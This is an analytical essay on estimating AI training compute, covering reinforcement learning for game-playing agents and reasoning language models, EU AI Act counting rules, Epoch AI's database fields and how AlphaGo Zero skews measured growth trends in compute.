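Agents often build on earlier agents, by starting from their weights or by distillation, in which a new network learns to imitate a teacher. The safest way to avoid double counting is to list each training run separately, note which runs each agent depends on, and count each run at most once. If an agent starts from an earlier agent's weights, only the part of the earlier run before the weights were copied counts toward the new agent's total. A teacher's run counts if the developer trained the teacher as a stage of the same training procedure, but not if the teacher was trained for another purpose.

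In AlphaStar's league, four agents for each race started from networks trained on human games, and DeepMind regularly reset the exploiters to those networks. The training on human games still counts only once per race. The January league doesn't count because, according to DeepMind's announcement of the final version, the new league did not start from agents trained in past experiments.

DeepMind trained a teacher specifically for AdA, a later agent for a new version of XLand. *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (2023) reports one week of training for the teacher and four for the final agent, on 64 TPU devices. The total is 320 device-weeks, and leaving out the teacher would lower it by a fifth.

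The rule matters most for the original XLand agents. From the second generation on, each population spent its first 4 billion steps partly imitating the best agent of the previous generation. The best agents from earlier generations also remained as co-players. This inheritance mattered, since the fifth generation did better than the fourth even when the fourth trained for equally long. The final agent's total should therefore include all five populations. Suppose each population took the same amount of compute, C, and a database listed each generation separately, with its ancestors' compute included. The entries would be C, 2C, 3C, 4C and 5C. Each would be correct by itself, but their sum would be 15C, three times the 5C that DeepMind used.

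## Language models trained by reinforcement learning

For years, language models avoided the accounting problems of game-playing systems. In pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, a model learns to predict text that already exists, so 6 × parameters × tokens is a good estimate. Around September 2024, developers began adding a larger stage of reinforcement learning to produce reasoning models, which write out their working before they answer. OpenAI's o1 was the first. In this stage, the model has to make its own training data:

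1. The model writes several answers to a problem, one token at a time.
2. A grader scores each answer. It can be a short program that checks the final result, or another language model.
3. The training program changes the weights so that high-scoring answers become more likely.
4. The changed model writes the next answers.

Reinforcement learning trains a language model with the same loop as DQN, except that each rollout is an answer and each decision is a token. Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, applied this loop to chess. They pretrained language models of 5 million to 1 billion parameters on human games, then used reinforcement learning on chess puzzles, with a reward of 1 if every move matched the solution and 0 otherwise. Where AlphaZero would run a tree search before each move, these models write out possible continuations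 as a string of moves and then choose one. The extra computation takes the form of extra tokens, so a compute estimate requires the length of the answers but not the number of simulations.

### FLOP per token

In a dense model, every parameter takes part in processing every token. With N parameters, a forward pass takes about 2N FLOP per token, and learning from a token takes about 6N. If the program trains once on every token the model writes:

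2N (generation) + 6N (learning) = 8N FLOP per token

Generation is then a quarter of the total, which is consistent with the s / (3r) ratio for one forward pass and one use per decision. Many large models are mixtures of experts, which use only some of their parameters for each token. For these, N is the number of active parameters.

Most training programs do more computation than this. Shen and colleagues count 10N per token because their method also runs a reference model, a frozen copy of the model from before reinforcement learning. The program compares the two models' probabilities for each token, which takes another forward pass, and penalizes the new model for drifting too far from the reference model. Without a reference model, their formula gives 8N.

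A grader model with M parameters adds about 2M FLOP for every token it reads or writes. If the model being trained has N parameters, a grader with 10N parameters that only reads the answers would add 20N FLOP per token, more than twice as much as generation and learning combined. A program that checks a puzzle or a sum adds almost no compute.

Discarding answers also raises generation's share of compute. Shen and colleagues used the common method GRPO (group relative policy optimization), which samples a group of answers to each problem and compares each score with the group's average. If all the answers are right, or all are wrong, the comparison provides no training signal, and a program can discard the group. If the program trains on only a fraction k of the generated tokens, generation's share of the combined compute for generation and training is 2 / (2 + 6k).

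| FLOP per generated token, in multiples of N | Generation | Reference model and grader | Learning | Share outside learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every answer used once | 2 | 0 | 6 | 25% |
| With a reference model | 2 | 2 | 6 | 40% |
| With a reference model and a grader of equal size | 2 | 4 | 6 | 50% |
| Half the answers discarded | 2 | 0 | 3 | 40% |
| Half discarded, with both extra models | 2 | 3 | 3 | 63% |
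| Nine in ten discarded | 2 | 0 | 0.6 | 77% |

For the row with half the answers discarded and both extra models included, we assume that the grader processes every answer and the reference model processes only those the program keeps.

Long answers need a further correction because the 2N and 6N figures omit the compute used for attention to earlier tokens. In a standard design, attention increases the compute of each pass by a fraction of roughly L / (12 × width), where L is the length of the answer in tokens and width is how many numbers the model carries for each token. For a width of 5,120, an answer of 10,000 tokens adds 16 percent, and one of 100,000 tokens more than doubles the total. The European Commission's guidelines on the AI Act set a similar condition for using the 6N formula, but they compare L / 12 with the number of parameters instead of the width. Practically every language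 model would meet that condition, even when long answers make the formula inaccurate.

### Why generation takes so much time

Generating answers takes a larger share of training time than of training FLOP. The model has to write each answer one token at a time, and the chip must fetch the weights from memory at every step. When the model learns from an answer, it can process all the tokens at once because they already exist.

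For example, a model with 14 billion parameters takes up 28 gigabytes in 16-bit numbers. An H100, a widely used Nvidia GPU, needs about 8 milliseconds to read that much from its memory. It could do about 8 × 10^12 operations in that time, but one token requires only 2.8 × 10^10. The chip would have to generate about 300 answers in parallel to use its full computing capacity, and some of that capacity would go unused as the shorter answers finished.

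In a 2026 comparison of research and training budgets, Epoch AI assumed 15 to 35 percent utilization for pretraining but only 5 to 20 percent for reinforcement learning. If generation uses a quarter of the FLOP and runs at 5 percent utilization, while learning runs at 30 percent, generation would take two thirds of the time and average utilization would be 13 percent. Similarly, the GPUs that chose moves for OpenAI Five ran at about a third of the learners' utilization.

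Estimates that apply a pretraining utilization rate to a reinforcement learning run tend to be too high. According to Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale?*, published in May 2025, reinforcement learning for Nvidia's reasoning model Llama-Nemotron Ultra took 140,000 H100-hours, or 1.5 × 10^23 FLOP at 30 percent utilization. At 5 to 20 percent, the estimate falls to between 2.5 × 10^22 and 10^23 FLOP. The number format adds to the uncertainty because Nvidia updated the weights in 16-bit precision but generated the answers in 8-bit, for which the chip's peak throughput is twice as high.

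### Phi-4-reasoning worked through

Microsoft published enough about Phi-4-reasoning, a 2025 model with 14 billion parameters, for an operation count. Its reinforcement learning lasted 90 steps. At each step, the model wrote 8 answers to each of 64 problems, and Epoch AI estimated from a graph that the answers averaged about 10,000 tokens:

90 × 64 × 8 × 10,000 = 4.6 × 10^8 tokens

learning: 6 × 14 billion × 4.6 × 10^8 = 3.9 × 10^19 FLOP

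generation: 2 × 14 billion × 4.6 × 10^8 = 1.3 × 10^19 FLOP

total: 5.2 × 10^19 FLOP

Epoch AI gives 4 × 10^19 FLOP because it used the 6N rule, which counts the compute for learning but not for generation. Including a reference model would raise the total to 6.5 × 10^19 FLOP, and correcting for long answers would raise it to about 7.5 × 10^19, nearly twice the published figure. The weakest input is the average answer length, which was estimated by eye as the midpoint of the graph, and the total is proportional to it.

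This matters little for the model as a whole, because its reinforcement learning took less than 0.01 percent as much compute as pretraining. It needed so little partly because the model had already been trained on reasoning generated by OpenAI's o3-mini. A model that had to learn good reasoning by trial and error would probably need far more compute for reinforcement learning.

Epoch AI estimates that reinforcement learning for DeepSeek-R1, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, took about 6 × 10^23 FLOP and generated 2 trillion tokens, which is 3 × 10^11 FLOP per token. The model has about 37 billion active parameters, so each token took about 8 FLOP per active parameter. Including the compute for a reference model would raise the total to 7.4 × 10^23 FLOP.

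### Reinforcement learning's share of training compute

Before reasoning models, most language models used about 100 times as much compute for pretraining as for post-training, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025). Toby Ord estimates in *How well does RL scale?* that reinforcement learning added only about 1% to the total training compute of the first reasoning models, compared with their base models.

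The share then seems to have risen quickly. OpenAI released o3 four months after o1 and reported ten times as much training compute, which Epoch AI takes to mean reinforcement learning alone. SemiAnalysis' *RL Environments and RL for Science* reports that both models, and the GPT-5 series after them, started from the same base model, GPT-4o. If o1's reinforcement learning took about 1 percent as much compute as pretraining, o3's would have taken about 10 percent. That fits Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026), which describes reinforcement learning as still a small fraction of the training cost at that point. (Adding up these models' totals would count GPT-4o's pretraining several times.)

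| Model | Reinforcement learning | Compared with |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-reasoning (2025) | 5 × 10^19 FLOP | under 0.01% of pretraining |
| Llama-Nemotron Ultra (2025) | about 10^23 FLOP | under 1% of the original model's pretraining |
| DeepSeek-R1 (2025) | 6 × 10^23 FLOP | 20% of pretraining |
| Evon (2026) | 763 GPU-hours | 1.4% of recorded GPU-hours |
| Composer 1.5 (2026) | not published | more than pretraining |

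These percentages don't all have the same base. The 20 percent figure for DeepSeek-R1 is relative to pretraining alone, and is equivalent to about 17 percent of the two stages together. The 1.4 percent figure for Evon, a model for Indian languages, is based on the GPU-hours listed in *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026). That list begins with continued pretraining, which normally means further training of an existing model, so it probably leaves out the original pretraining. Reinforcement learning also tends to achieve fewer FLOP per GPU-hour than pretraining, so its share of Evon's total training FLOP is likely lower than 1.4 percent.

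Composer 1.5 is a coding model from the software company Cursor. Digital Applied's *Post-Training Is the Moat* (2026) reports that Cursor disclosed using more compute for reinforcement learning than for pretraining the base model. This is a second-hand account on a marketing blog, and it gives no compute figures.

These runs can be long. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) describes a single run of 100,000 GPU-hours on a model with 8 billion parameters, about 130 times as many hours as Evon's. The whole study took more than 400,000 GPU-hours, so three quarters went to other runs. The compute total for a finished model would normally leave those out.

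Shen and colleagues studied how best to divide a fixed compute budget between pretraining and reinforcement learning. For their 20-million-parameter chess model, the best share for reinforcement learning rose from 5 percent to 32 percent as the total budget grew. At small budgets, more pretraining helped most, because a weak model rarely produces correct answers to learn from. Reinforcement learning clearly improved the model's chance of solving a puzzle on the first try, but it made little difference when the larger models had 16 tries, and additional pretraining often helped more in that case. These results from small chess models may not apply to commercial language models.

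In May 2025, Epoch AI expected the compute used for reinforcement learning to catch up with the largest training runs within perhaps a year if it kept growing tenfold every few months, and then to slow to the general growth rate of about fourfold a year. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google haven't published the figures needed to test this forecast. It seems plausible that reinforcement learning accounts for tens of percent of training compute in the leading models of late 2026, but the evidence is indirect, and the share varies enormously between models in the examples above.

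### What EU rules count

The European Commission's July 2025 guidelines for the AI Act define training compute in two ways. To decide whether a model meets the indicative threshold of 10^23 FLOP for a general-purpose model, a developer counts the compute "directly contributing to parameter updates". To decide whether it passes the 10^25 FLOP threshold for systemic risk, the developer counts cumulative compute, which generally includes all compute that contributed to the model's capabilities.

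The cumulative total includes the forward passes that generated training data, unless the data are publicly accessible. It also includes the compute used to generate data that were later discarded. In the Commission's example, a developer who generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10 must count the generation of all 100. If the samples are of equal length, generation takes 200N FLOP per token of sample length and learning takes 60N. Counting only the learning would make the estimate 4.3 times too low.

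The term "reinforcement learning" does not appear in the annex on training compute. However, a model trained this way generates answers and then trains on them, so the rule for synthetic data seems to cover those answers. Recital 97 of the Act, which appears in a Commission consultation paper hosted by Open Future (2025), also lists reinforcement learning among the ways of training general-purpose models. It is less clear whether the compute used to generate the answers counts toward the 10^23 threshold. One could argue that it does not, because only the forward and backward passes on kept answers contribute "directly" to an update, or that it does, because no update could happen without the answers.

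| Computation | Counts toward the 10^25 threshold? |
|---|---|
| Generating non-public training data, including discarded samples | Yes |
| Training a base model whose weights the developer reuses | Yes |
| Running a grader or a reference model | Not mentioned, but yes under the general rule |
| Training a reward model (a grader that learned to score answers) | No |
| Training a teacher for distillation | No |
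| Generating data that are publicly accessible | No |
| Purely diagnostic evaluations and failed experiments | No |

The treatment of teacher models matches the compromise suggested earlier for game-playing systems. Phi-4-reasoning's total would therefore include o3-mini's forward passes if the resulting data weren't public, but not o3-mini's training. Excluding reward models is harder to justify if the goal is to estimate the compute needed to reproduce a model, because a second team would also have to train a reward model unless the developer had released it.

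A developer might also publish the answers from its reinforcement learning and argue that, under the exemption for public data, the compute used to generate them no longer counts. The general rule weighs against this, since that compute plainly contributed to the model's capabilities, but the text doesn't rule it out.

Leaving out the compute used to generate answers often has little effect on the final figure. If reinforcement learning takes 20 percent as much compute as pretraining and the program uses every answer once, the omission lowers the total by about 4 percent, well within the 30 percent error the Commission allows. If the two stages use equal compute, it lowers the total by 12.5 percent. If the program discards nine in ten answers, the estimate omits most of the compute in the reinforcement learning stage.

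How compute is counted can matter more for companies that build on someone else's model. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a company that modifies a model becomes its legal provider if the modification takes more than a third of the original training compute. If the learning alone takes 27 percent of the original compute, adding generation at the usual ratio brings the total to 36 percent, which is above the limit. If the original model was above the systemic-risk threshold, the company also takes on the extra duties for such models.

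No later change to these counting rules has appeared. The EU amended the AI Act in July 2026 through the Digital Omnibus regulation, but Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) lists no change to how developers count compute and still gives the 10^23 threshold. Bertuzzi's *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026) reported that experts and EU governments had urged the Commission to update the systemic-risk threshold because tens of models were about to pass it, but the Commission had not committed to doing so. Enforcement began in August 2026, when the EU's AI Office gained its powers over general-purpose models on the 2nd and sent developers its first formal requests for information on the 24th, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

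### Teams of agents

Developers increasingly run language models as teams of agents, which can look like the leagues and populations used to train game-playing systems. In September 2026, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. According to Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026), about 10,000 agents found it in 88 hours. AlphaStar's league had only 12 agents in training, but each was a network whose weights changed as it played. A team working on a proof normally runs on finished weights, so its compute counts as use of the model rather than training, however large the team is.

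The amounts can still be large. OpenAI hasn't published the number of tokens or the size of the model, so the following figures are only an illustration. If each agent wrote 50 tokens per second without pause, and the model had 100 billion active parameters:

10,000 × 88 × 3,600 × 50 = 1.6 × 10^11 tokens

2 × 100 billion × 1.6 × 10^11 = 3.2 × 10^22 FLOP

That is about as much as AlphaGo Zero's three-day training run used. Sharing notes or messages doesn't make this training, even if it helps the agents do better, because their weights don't change.

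If a developer trains a later model on what the agents wrote, the compute used to generate that text becomes part of the later model's training compute, just as the compute for self-play games is part of AlphaGo Zero's. Under the Commission's rule for non-public data, the total would also include the compute used for failed attempts that the developer discarded. Training only on the published proof would add just the compute for learning from it, since the proof is publicly accessible.

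It is harder to decide whether to count the compute that generated conversations with customers. The developer would have used that compute anyway to provide the service, so the conversations resemble the photographs that AlexNet learned from. But they are also non-public data that a model produced, and the Commission's rule makes no exception for data originally generated for another purpose. It seems best to list this compute separately, because including it could make a model's training total depend mainly on how many customers the previous model had.

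Agents also do AI research. The Commission excludes compute that improves a model "only through lessons learnt by humans", such as exploratory experiments. This exclusion doesn't strictly apply when an agent runs the experiments and decides how to change the training method, because no human has to learn anything. The reproduction test is clearer here. It leaves the agents' research out of the total, like any other tuning, if another team could simply copy the resulting method. But if the agents choose data or settings during the training run, their work counts as part of the run, like the automatic tuning in Capture the Flag.

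## Recording an estimate in a database

The European Commission gives developers a rule for the compute used to generate their training data. Epoch AI's database, where many readers will look up a figure for AlphaGo Zero or OpenAI Five, doesn't seem to have one, so its totals for game-playing systems don't all measure the same thing.

### The main fields

Epoch AI publishes a definition for each field and the number of models for which it has filled the field in. In November 2026, the database had 3,731 models:

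| Field | Contents | Models with an entry |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Total FLOP, pretraining plus finetuning | 1,429 (38%) |
| Estimation method | Reported, hardware, operation counting, cost or benchmarks | 1,449 (39%) |
| Training compute notes | Free text giving the evidence and reasoning | 1,690 (45%) |
| Confidence | How far off the recorded values might be | 3,535 (95%) |
| Base model | The model this one was finetuned from, if any | 709 (19%) |
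| Domain | Broad area, such as language | 3,658 (98%) |
| Hardware quantity | Number of chips | 860 (23%) |
| Training time | Hours from start to finish, not chip-hours | 558 (15%) |

The definition of training compute includes finetuning, so a long second stage of self-play belongs in the main figure even if Epoch AI also records it in the finetuning column.

In a finetuned model's entry, the fields for compute, training time and hardware may cover different training runs. Training compute includes the base model's compute, but training time leaves out the base model's training if its developer had already published that model. For example, Epoch AI's table of training clusters lists 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP for both Google's language model PaLM and its finetuned version, Flan-PaLM, but 6,144 chips for PaLM and 512 for Flan-PaLM. Nearly all of Flan-PaLM's compute comes from training PaLM, on hardware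 that isn't listed in Flan-PaLM's entry.

Analysts can use the domain field to study game-playing systems separately. A model can have several domains. Meta's CICERO, for example, could count as both games and language because it plays the negotiation game Diplomacy by writing messages to other players.

### Confidence bands

Epoch AI uses three confidence labels, each defined as a 90 percent interval: "Confident" means within a factor of 3, "Likely" within a factor of 10, and "Speculative" within a factor of about 31. Our World in Data's *Notable AI models*, which charts Epoch AI's figures, describes the usual basis for each label. A developer's statement that it used 30,000 H100s for 45 days would make an estimate Confident. A detailed leak about the number of chips would make it Likely, and a guess based on models with similar abilities would make it Speculative.

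The confidence label covers training compute, parameter count and dataset size, and describes the least certain of the recorded values. A model whose compute is known exactly can therefore be labeled Speculative because its dataset size is uncertain. Models without a compute figure can also have a label, which is why 95 percent of models are labeled but only 38 percent have a compute figure.

The bands describe uncertainty about a number once the estimator has decided what to count, but they don't cover that decision. For AlphaGo Zero, an estimate that counts only learning can be made from figures DeepMind published, so it would easily qualify as Confident. Including self-play requires assumptions about game length and search tree reuse, but the result is still probably within a factor of 3 of the true value. The two estimates could therefore both be labeled Confident even though they differ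 by a factor of 500.

### No rule for choosing moves

According to the field definition, staff should enter training compute when a developer reports it, or calculate it from GPU-hours or "backpropagation gradient updates". For an image network, the two calculations should roughly agree. For a system with tree search, the calculation from updates counts only the learning, while the one from GPU-hours counts all the work those GPUs did, which may include the search.

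An estimate based on chip-hours can also leave out the search. AlphaGo Zero's learner ran on GPUs, while self-play, including the search, ran on TPUs, so someone who took "GPU-hours" literally would count only the learning. Running 64 GPUs for 40 days at 33 percent of the peak speeds OpenAI listed for that period gives between 4.4 × 10^20 and 6.2 × 10^20 FLOP, close to the figure from counting the operations used for learning.

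Neither the field definitions nor the estimation page mentions self-play, search or the compute used for choosing moves. Epoch AI's *Epoch Database Guide*, an older set of instructions for contributors, comes closest. It measures the dataset size of a reinforcement learning system in timesteps, and multiplies the number of training examples by three forward passes. Applying this to AlphaGo Zero's 29 million games of about 211 moves gives:

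29 million × 211 = 6.1 × 10^9 timesteps

6.1 × 10^9 × 3 × 3.36 × 10^10 = 6.2 × 10^20 FLOP

A contributor who followed the guide correctly would therefore leave out the 1,600 evaluations behind each move without ever deciding to.

The method field doesn't distinguish the low total for AlphaGo Zero from the high one either, because "operation counting" describes both. Erben and colleagues (including Jaime Sevilla, who also worked on Epoch AI's database) propose a better default for regulators, which is to include all computation that directly contributes to updating the final model unless a stated rule excludes it. People could still argue about whether self-play contributes "directly", but an estimator would have to give a reason for omitting it.

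### Checking five entries

Epoch AI's table of training clusters gives each model's compute and, for some, the number of chips. It doesn't show the method, notes or confidence label. Comparing the values with independent calculations gives a good idea of what most of them include:

| Entry | Recorded FLOP | Chips | Closest calculation | Includes choosing moves? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero | 6.5 × 10^20 | not given | Learning in the 40-day run: 6.4 × 10^20 | No |
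| OpenAI Five | 6.7 × 10^22 | 1,536 | OpenAI's count for its optimizers: 6.7 × 10^22 | No |
| AlphaStar | 1.1 × 10^23 | 384 | The whole league, on boards at 18% utilization | Probably |
| Libratus | 5.5 × 10^20 | not given | 25 million core-hours at 18% | Probably |
| Pluribus | 6.6 × 10^16 | not given | 12,400 core-hours at 4% | Probably |

The recorded value for AlphaGo Zero, 6.5 × 10^20 FLOP, almost exactly matches its learning compute. Rounding the forward pass up to 3.4 × 10^10 FLOP reproduces the recorded value. The full total, including self-play, is about 3.4 × 10^23 FLOP. Even if the entry were labelled Speculative, the top of its band would be 2.0 × 10^22 FLOP, and the full total is 17 times that.

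The OpenAI Five entry also covers only learning, but it omits much less, since choosing moves would add about a third. The figure of 1,536 chips is the peak number of optimizer GPUs during the run, not an average. It excludes the GPUs that chose moves and the CPUs that ran the game.

The AlphaStar entry lists 384 chips, or 12 agents times 32 TPUs, which suggests that it covers the entire league, including actors. The field should hold the number of chips, but these TPUs were almost certainly four-chip boards, so the correct quantity is probably 1,536. To produce the recorded compute in 44 days, 384 chips would have had to run at 61 percent of their peak. With 384 boards, utilization falls to 18 percent, which is more plausible for a run in which half the hardware was used to choose moves. The compute value therefore looks reasonable, though some doubt remains because the learners' boards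 alone would give 1.0 × 10^23 FLOP at 33 percent utilization.

**Libratus and Pluribus.** Both programs ran on ordinary processors, so an estimate from core-hours includes both playing and learning. However, the two entries seem to assume different speeds per core. Libratus took 8,300 times as much compute as Pluribus according to the recorded values. The ratio of their core-hours is 1,200, or 2,000 if Libratus's figure includes its match, and is a better guide because the programs are so similar.

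The five entries are not directly comparable. The recorded values show OpenAI Five using about 100 times as much compute as AlphaGo Zero, but when both learning and choosing moves are counted for each system, AlphaGo Zero used nearly four times as much as OpenAI Five. Comparing AlphaStar with OpenAI Five is safer, because neither searched before each move and little is missing from OpenAI Five's total.

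AlphaZero's entry also covers only learning, so spreading its compute over the 5,064 listed chips and 34 hours of training implies 0.2 percent utilization. KataGo's entry of 2.3 × 10^19 FLOP is about one-ninetieth of the estimate based on its chip-time. GOAT, the entry for DeepMind's XLand agents, lists 2.4 × 10^22 FLOP. That fits eight agents if the hardware is counted in boards or thirty if it is counted in chips, and a reader can't tell which without the notes.

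### Values that change

Epoch AI seems to have revised some of these entries substantially. In April 2024, it put AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero above 10^23 FLOP and found no later game-playing models at that scale. Its *Large-Scale AI Models* (2024), last updated that October, still counted two models from 2017 above that threshold. The table of training clusters now lists both AlphaGo models far below the threshold and AlphaStar above it.

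AlphaGo Master's value is now 3.4 × 10^20 FLOP, about half of AlphaGo Zero's. Both values were much larger in an early dataset but had the same ratio, so Epoch AI may have scaled them down together. AlphaStar's value rose, probably from the estimate of about 6 × 10^22 FLOP that Robi Rahman had defended by treating the TPUs as chips.

There is a reasonable case for recording the lower AlphaGo figures, which count only learning compute. Learning compute means much the same thing for a Go program as for an image network, and estimating it takes less guesswork. Anyone who records these figures should also count only learning compute for AlphaStar, and should state this rule in the database.

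The entries in Epoch AI's *Changelog*, which run from June 2024 to July 2025, describe changes to the documentation and the display, not to individual models, so they don't explain the revisions. Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* (2025) describes the downloadable file as updated daily, so anyone who publishes an analysis should keep a copy of the file and give the download date.

### A fuller record

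The database already has room for some of the missing information. DataHub's *All AI Models*, a description of a copy of the file, lists columns for a lower and an upper bound on training compute, chip-hours, and post-training compute. It lists none for acting or environment compute. An estimator can put those in the notes, or keep a separate record such as this one for OpenAI Five:

| Field | Entry |
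|---|---|
| Version | The agent that beat the world champions in April 2019 |
| Domain | Games |
| Base model | None |
| Training compute | 8.9 × 10^22 FLOP (7.0 to 9.8 × 10^22), learning plus acting |
| Learning compute | 6.7 × 10^22 (6.2 to 7.1 × 10^22), reported by OpenAI from an operation count |
| Acting compute | 2.2 × 10^22 (0.8 to 2.8 × 10^22), estimated from how often the learner used each decision |
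| Environment compute | At most about 1.6 × 10^22, on CPUs; not in the total |
| Networks trained | One, which controlled all five heroes |
| Dataset size | About 1.1 × 10^13 timesteps, from 45,000 years of play |
| Learning hardware | 480 to 1,536 GPUs |
| Other hardware | A second pool of GPUs for choosing moves; 80,000 to 172,800 CPUs for the game |
| Training time | 180 days (4,320 hours), without pauses |
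| Left out | Rerun, tuning runs and evaluation games |
| Confidence | Confident (within a factor of 3) |

The range for learning comes from the margin of 50 petaflop/s-days that OpenAI gave for its count, while the range for acting reflects how much data reuse varied during the run. The highest values for all parts, including the environment, add up to 1.1 × 10^23 FLOP, so the total stays well within the Confident band whichever parts are included.

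If a database lists learning, acting and environment compute separately, someone comparing OpenAI Five with AlphaGo Zero can count either learning alone or learning plus acting for both systems. The estimator should enter AlphaGo Zero's environment compute as unknown rather than zero, because a zero would suggest that someone had checked.

### Notability and the frontier flag

Analysts often work with a subset of the database, so the labels that define it can affect their results. In November 2026, 1,128 models had at least one notability label. Epoch AI's *Inclusion* lists the grounds for notability: more than 5,000 citations, a high training cost, over a million monthly users, the best performance on some task at the time, or historical significance. Staff can also add models of similar importance at their discretion. Epoch AI's main database page gives the citation threshold as 1,000.

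A model meets the cost criterion for notability if its training cost more than $1 million in 2023 dollars or 1 percent of the cost of the most expensive model so far, whichever is greater. Whether a model qualifies can depend on whether the estimator counts self-play. Renting the hardware for self-play in AlphaGo Zero's 40-day run would have cost an outsider about $9 million. The learner used only about 61,000 GPU-hours, which would reach $1 million only at a price above $16 per GPU-hour. AlphaGo Zero is notable on other grounds, but including or excluding self-play could decide whether a less famous system qualifies.

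The criteria also make the sample of game-playing systems uneven. Epoch AI gives *Scaling scaling laws with board games* as an example of a paper to exclude, because its models were small and not meant to achieve the best results. Coverage is most thorough for language and vision models released since 2018. Some listed systems, such as DeepNash, have no compute figure. When a developer trained several versions of a system, Epoch AI generally records the one that used the most compute.

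The "frontier" flag marks models that were among the largest by training compute when they came out, and 138 models have it. Epoch AI gives the cutoff as the top 5 in its field definitions, but as the top 10 in its overview and on the main database page. It clarified the criterion in May 2025, but the changelog entry doesn't include the number.

The cutoff affects which models in the AlphaGo family count as frontier models. AlphaGo Zero ranks fifth, AlphaGo Master tenth and AlphaZero twelfth when the models in the table of training clusters are ranked by their recorded compute at the time of release. AlphaGo Zero would be a frontier model under either definition, AlphaGo Master only under the wider one, and AlphaZero under neither. If their totals included self-play, they would rank first, second and third.

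The recorded date can also affect how a model's compute ranks against that of earlier models. OpenAI Five's entry uses the date of its paper, December 2019, which places it second, behind AlphaStar. OpenAI had finished training it by the match in April. If the entry used the April date, OpenAI Five would rank first, with nearly eight times the compute of any earlier model in the table.

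## How game-playing systems change the measured growth of AI compute

Researchers usually measure the growth of AI compute with a log-linear regression. They plot the logarithm of each system's training compute against its publication date and fit a straight line, whose slope is the growth in powers of ten per year. One system with very high training compute can make that slope steeper if it was published late in the series, or shallower if it was published early.

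Take seven systems, one a year from 2012 to 2018, whose compute rises by exactly 0.6 powers of ten each year. Then multiply the 2017 system's compute by 100, which lifts it by two powers of ten. The slope changes by:

lift × years after the midpoint ÷ sum of the squared distances from the midpoint

The midpoint is 2015, so 2017 lies two years after it, and the squared distances (9 + 4 + 1 + 0 + 1 + 4 + 9) add up to 28. The slope rises by 2 × 2 / 28 = 0.14. In a series from 2016 to 2022, the same system lies two years before the midpoint, so the slope falls by 0.14. In a series from 2012 to 2022, it is the midpoint, and the slope stays the same. Dividing 3.61 by the slope gives the doubling time in months:

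| Series | 2017 system | Slope | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2012–2018 | On the line | 0.60 | 4.0x | 6.0 months |
| 2012–2018 | Raised 100 times | 0.74 | 5.5x | 4.9 months |
| 2016–2022 | Raised 100 times | 0.46 | 2.9x | 7.9 months |
| 2012–2022 | Raised 100 times | 0.60 | 4.0x | 6.0 months |

In the last row, the slope is unchanged but the line fits less well. R², the share of the variation that the line explains, falls from 1 to 0.92.

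AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero, both from 2017, have affected published growth rates in all three of these ways. A hundredfold increase is smaller than the actual uncertainty, because including self-play multiplies AlphaGo Zero's estimated total by about 500.

### From 3.4 months to more than two years

OpenAI found in 2018 that training compute had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012, growing about 11.5-fold a year. It selected well-known results that used a lot of compute for their time, and its series ended with AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero in late 2017. Compute increased 300,000-fold from AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero, which is 18.2 doublings in about 61 months, or one every 3.3 months. AlexNet and AlphaGo Zero alone therefore nearly reproduce OpenAI's result. If only the compute AlphaGo Zero used for learning is counted, the increase is about 1,400-fold and the doubling time is 5.8 months.

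Training compute was already growing fast before AlphaGo Zero, though perhaps not quite as fast as OpenAI's headline figure. OpenAI's estimate for Google's neural translation system (September 2016) gives a doubling time of 3.5 months from AlexNet, but it includes a rough factor of 32 for the extra data behind the commercial version. The count for Neural Architecture Search (November 2016) needs no such adjustment and gives 4.1 months.

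In *Interpreting AI compute trends*, Carey (2018) projected such growth forward from AlphaGo Zero's 1,860 petaflop/s-days, with a doubling time of 3.5 months. Carey concluded that the trend would become unaffordable within 3.5 to 10 years. If it had continued until private companies reached their spending limit, around April 2022, the largest training run would have used about 1.1 × 10^27 FLOP. The largest run by that date in Epoch AI's current table, Google's language model PaLM, used 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP, about 450 times less. Carey meant the projection as an upper limit, but the size of the gap also depends heavily on the starting point. A projection from ResNeXt, an image model and the largest other system of mid-2018, would have been 24 times PaLM's compute.

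By 2021 AlphaGo Zero had begun to lower the measured growth rate. alexlyzhov counted less than one doubling in the size of the largest runs between 2018 and 2021, compared with about ten between 2015 and 2018, and concluded that OpenAI's trend had ended around the time OpenAI published it. *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (Sevilla, Heim and colleagues, 2022) summarizes this as a doubling time of more than two years for 2018 to 2020.

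Compute growth over this period looks nearly stagnant or rapid depending on whether it is measured from AlphaGo Zero or ResNeXt. On alexlyzhov's figures, GPT-3, the language model that OpenAI released in May 2020, used only 1.5 times as much compute as AlphaGo Zero, which implies a doubling time of more than four years. GPT-3 used 36 times as much as ResNeXt, a system from two years earlier, which implies a doubling every 4.8 months. Both growth rates are fragile because each is based on only two systems.

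### A separate trend for large systems

Sevilla and colleagues used a larger dataset of 123 milestone systems from 1952 to 2022 to try to reconcile these results. Over the same period as OpenAI's analysis, compute in their data doubled every 3.7 months, so the small size of OpenAI's sample doesn't explain its result. From 2012 to 2022, the doubling time was 5.7 months.

"Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning" considers two explanations for why its growth estimate differs from OpenAI's. Either a single trend slowed after 2017, or a separate trend of very large systems began in late 2015 and OpenAI's analysis combined the two. The paper favors the second explanation and dates the new trend from AlphaGo Fan, the version of AlphaGo that beat the European Go champion Fan Hui in October 2015.

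| Systems | Period | Number | Doubling time | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 1952–2010 | 19 | 21.3 months | 17.0–29.3 |
| Regular-scale | 2010–2022 | 72 | 5.7 months | 4.3–9.0 |
| Large-scale | 2015–2022 | 16 | 9.9 months | 7.7–17.1 |

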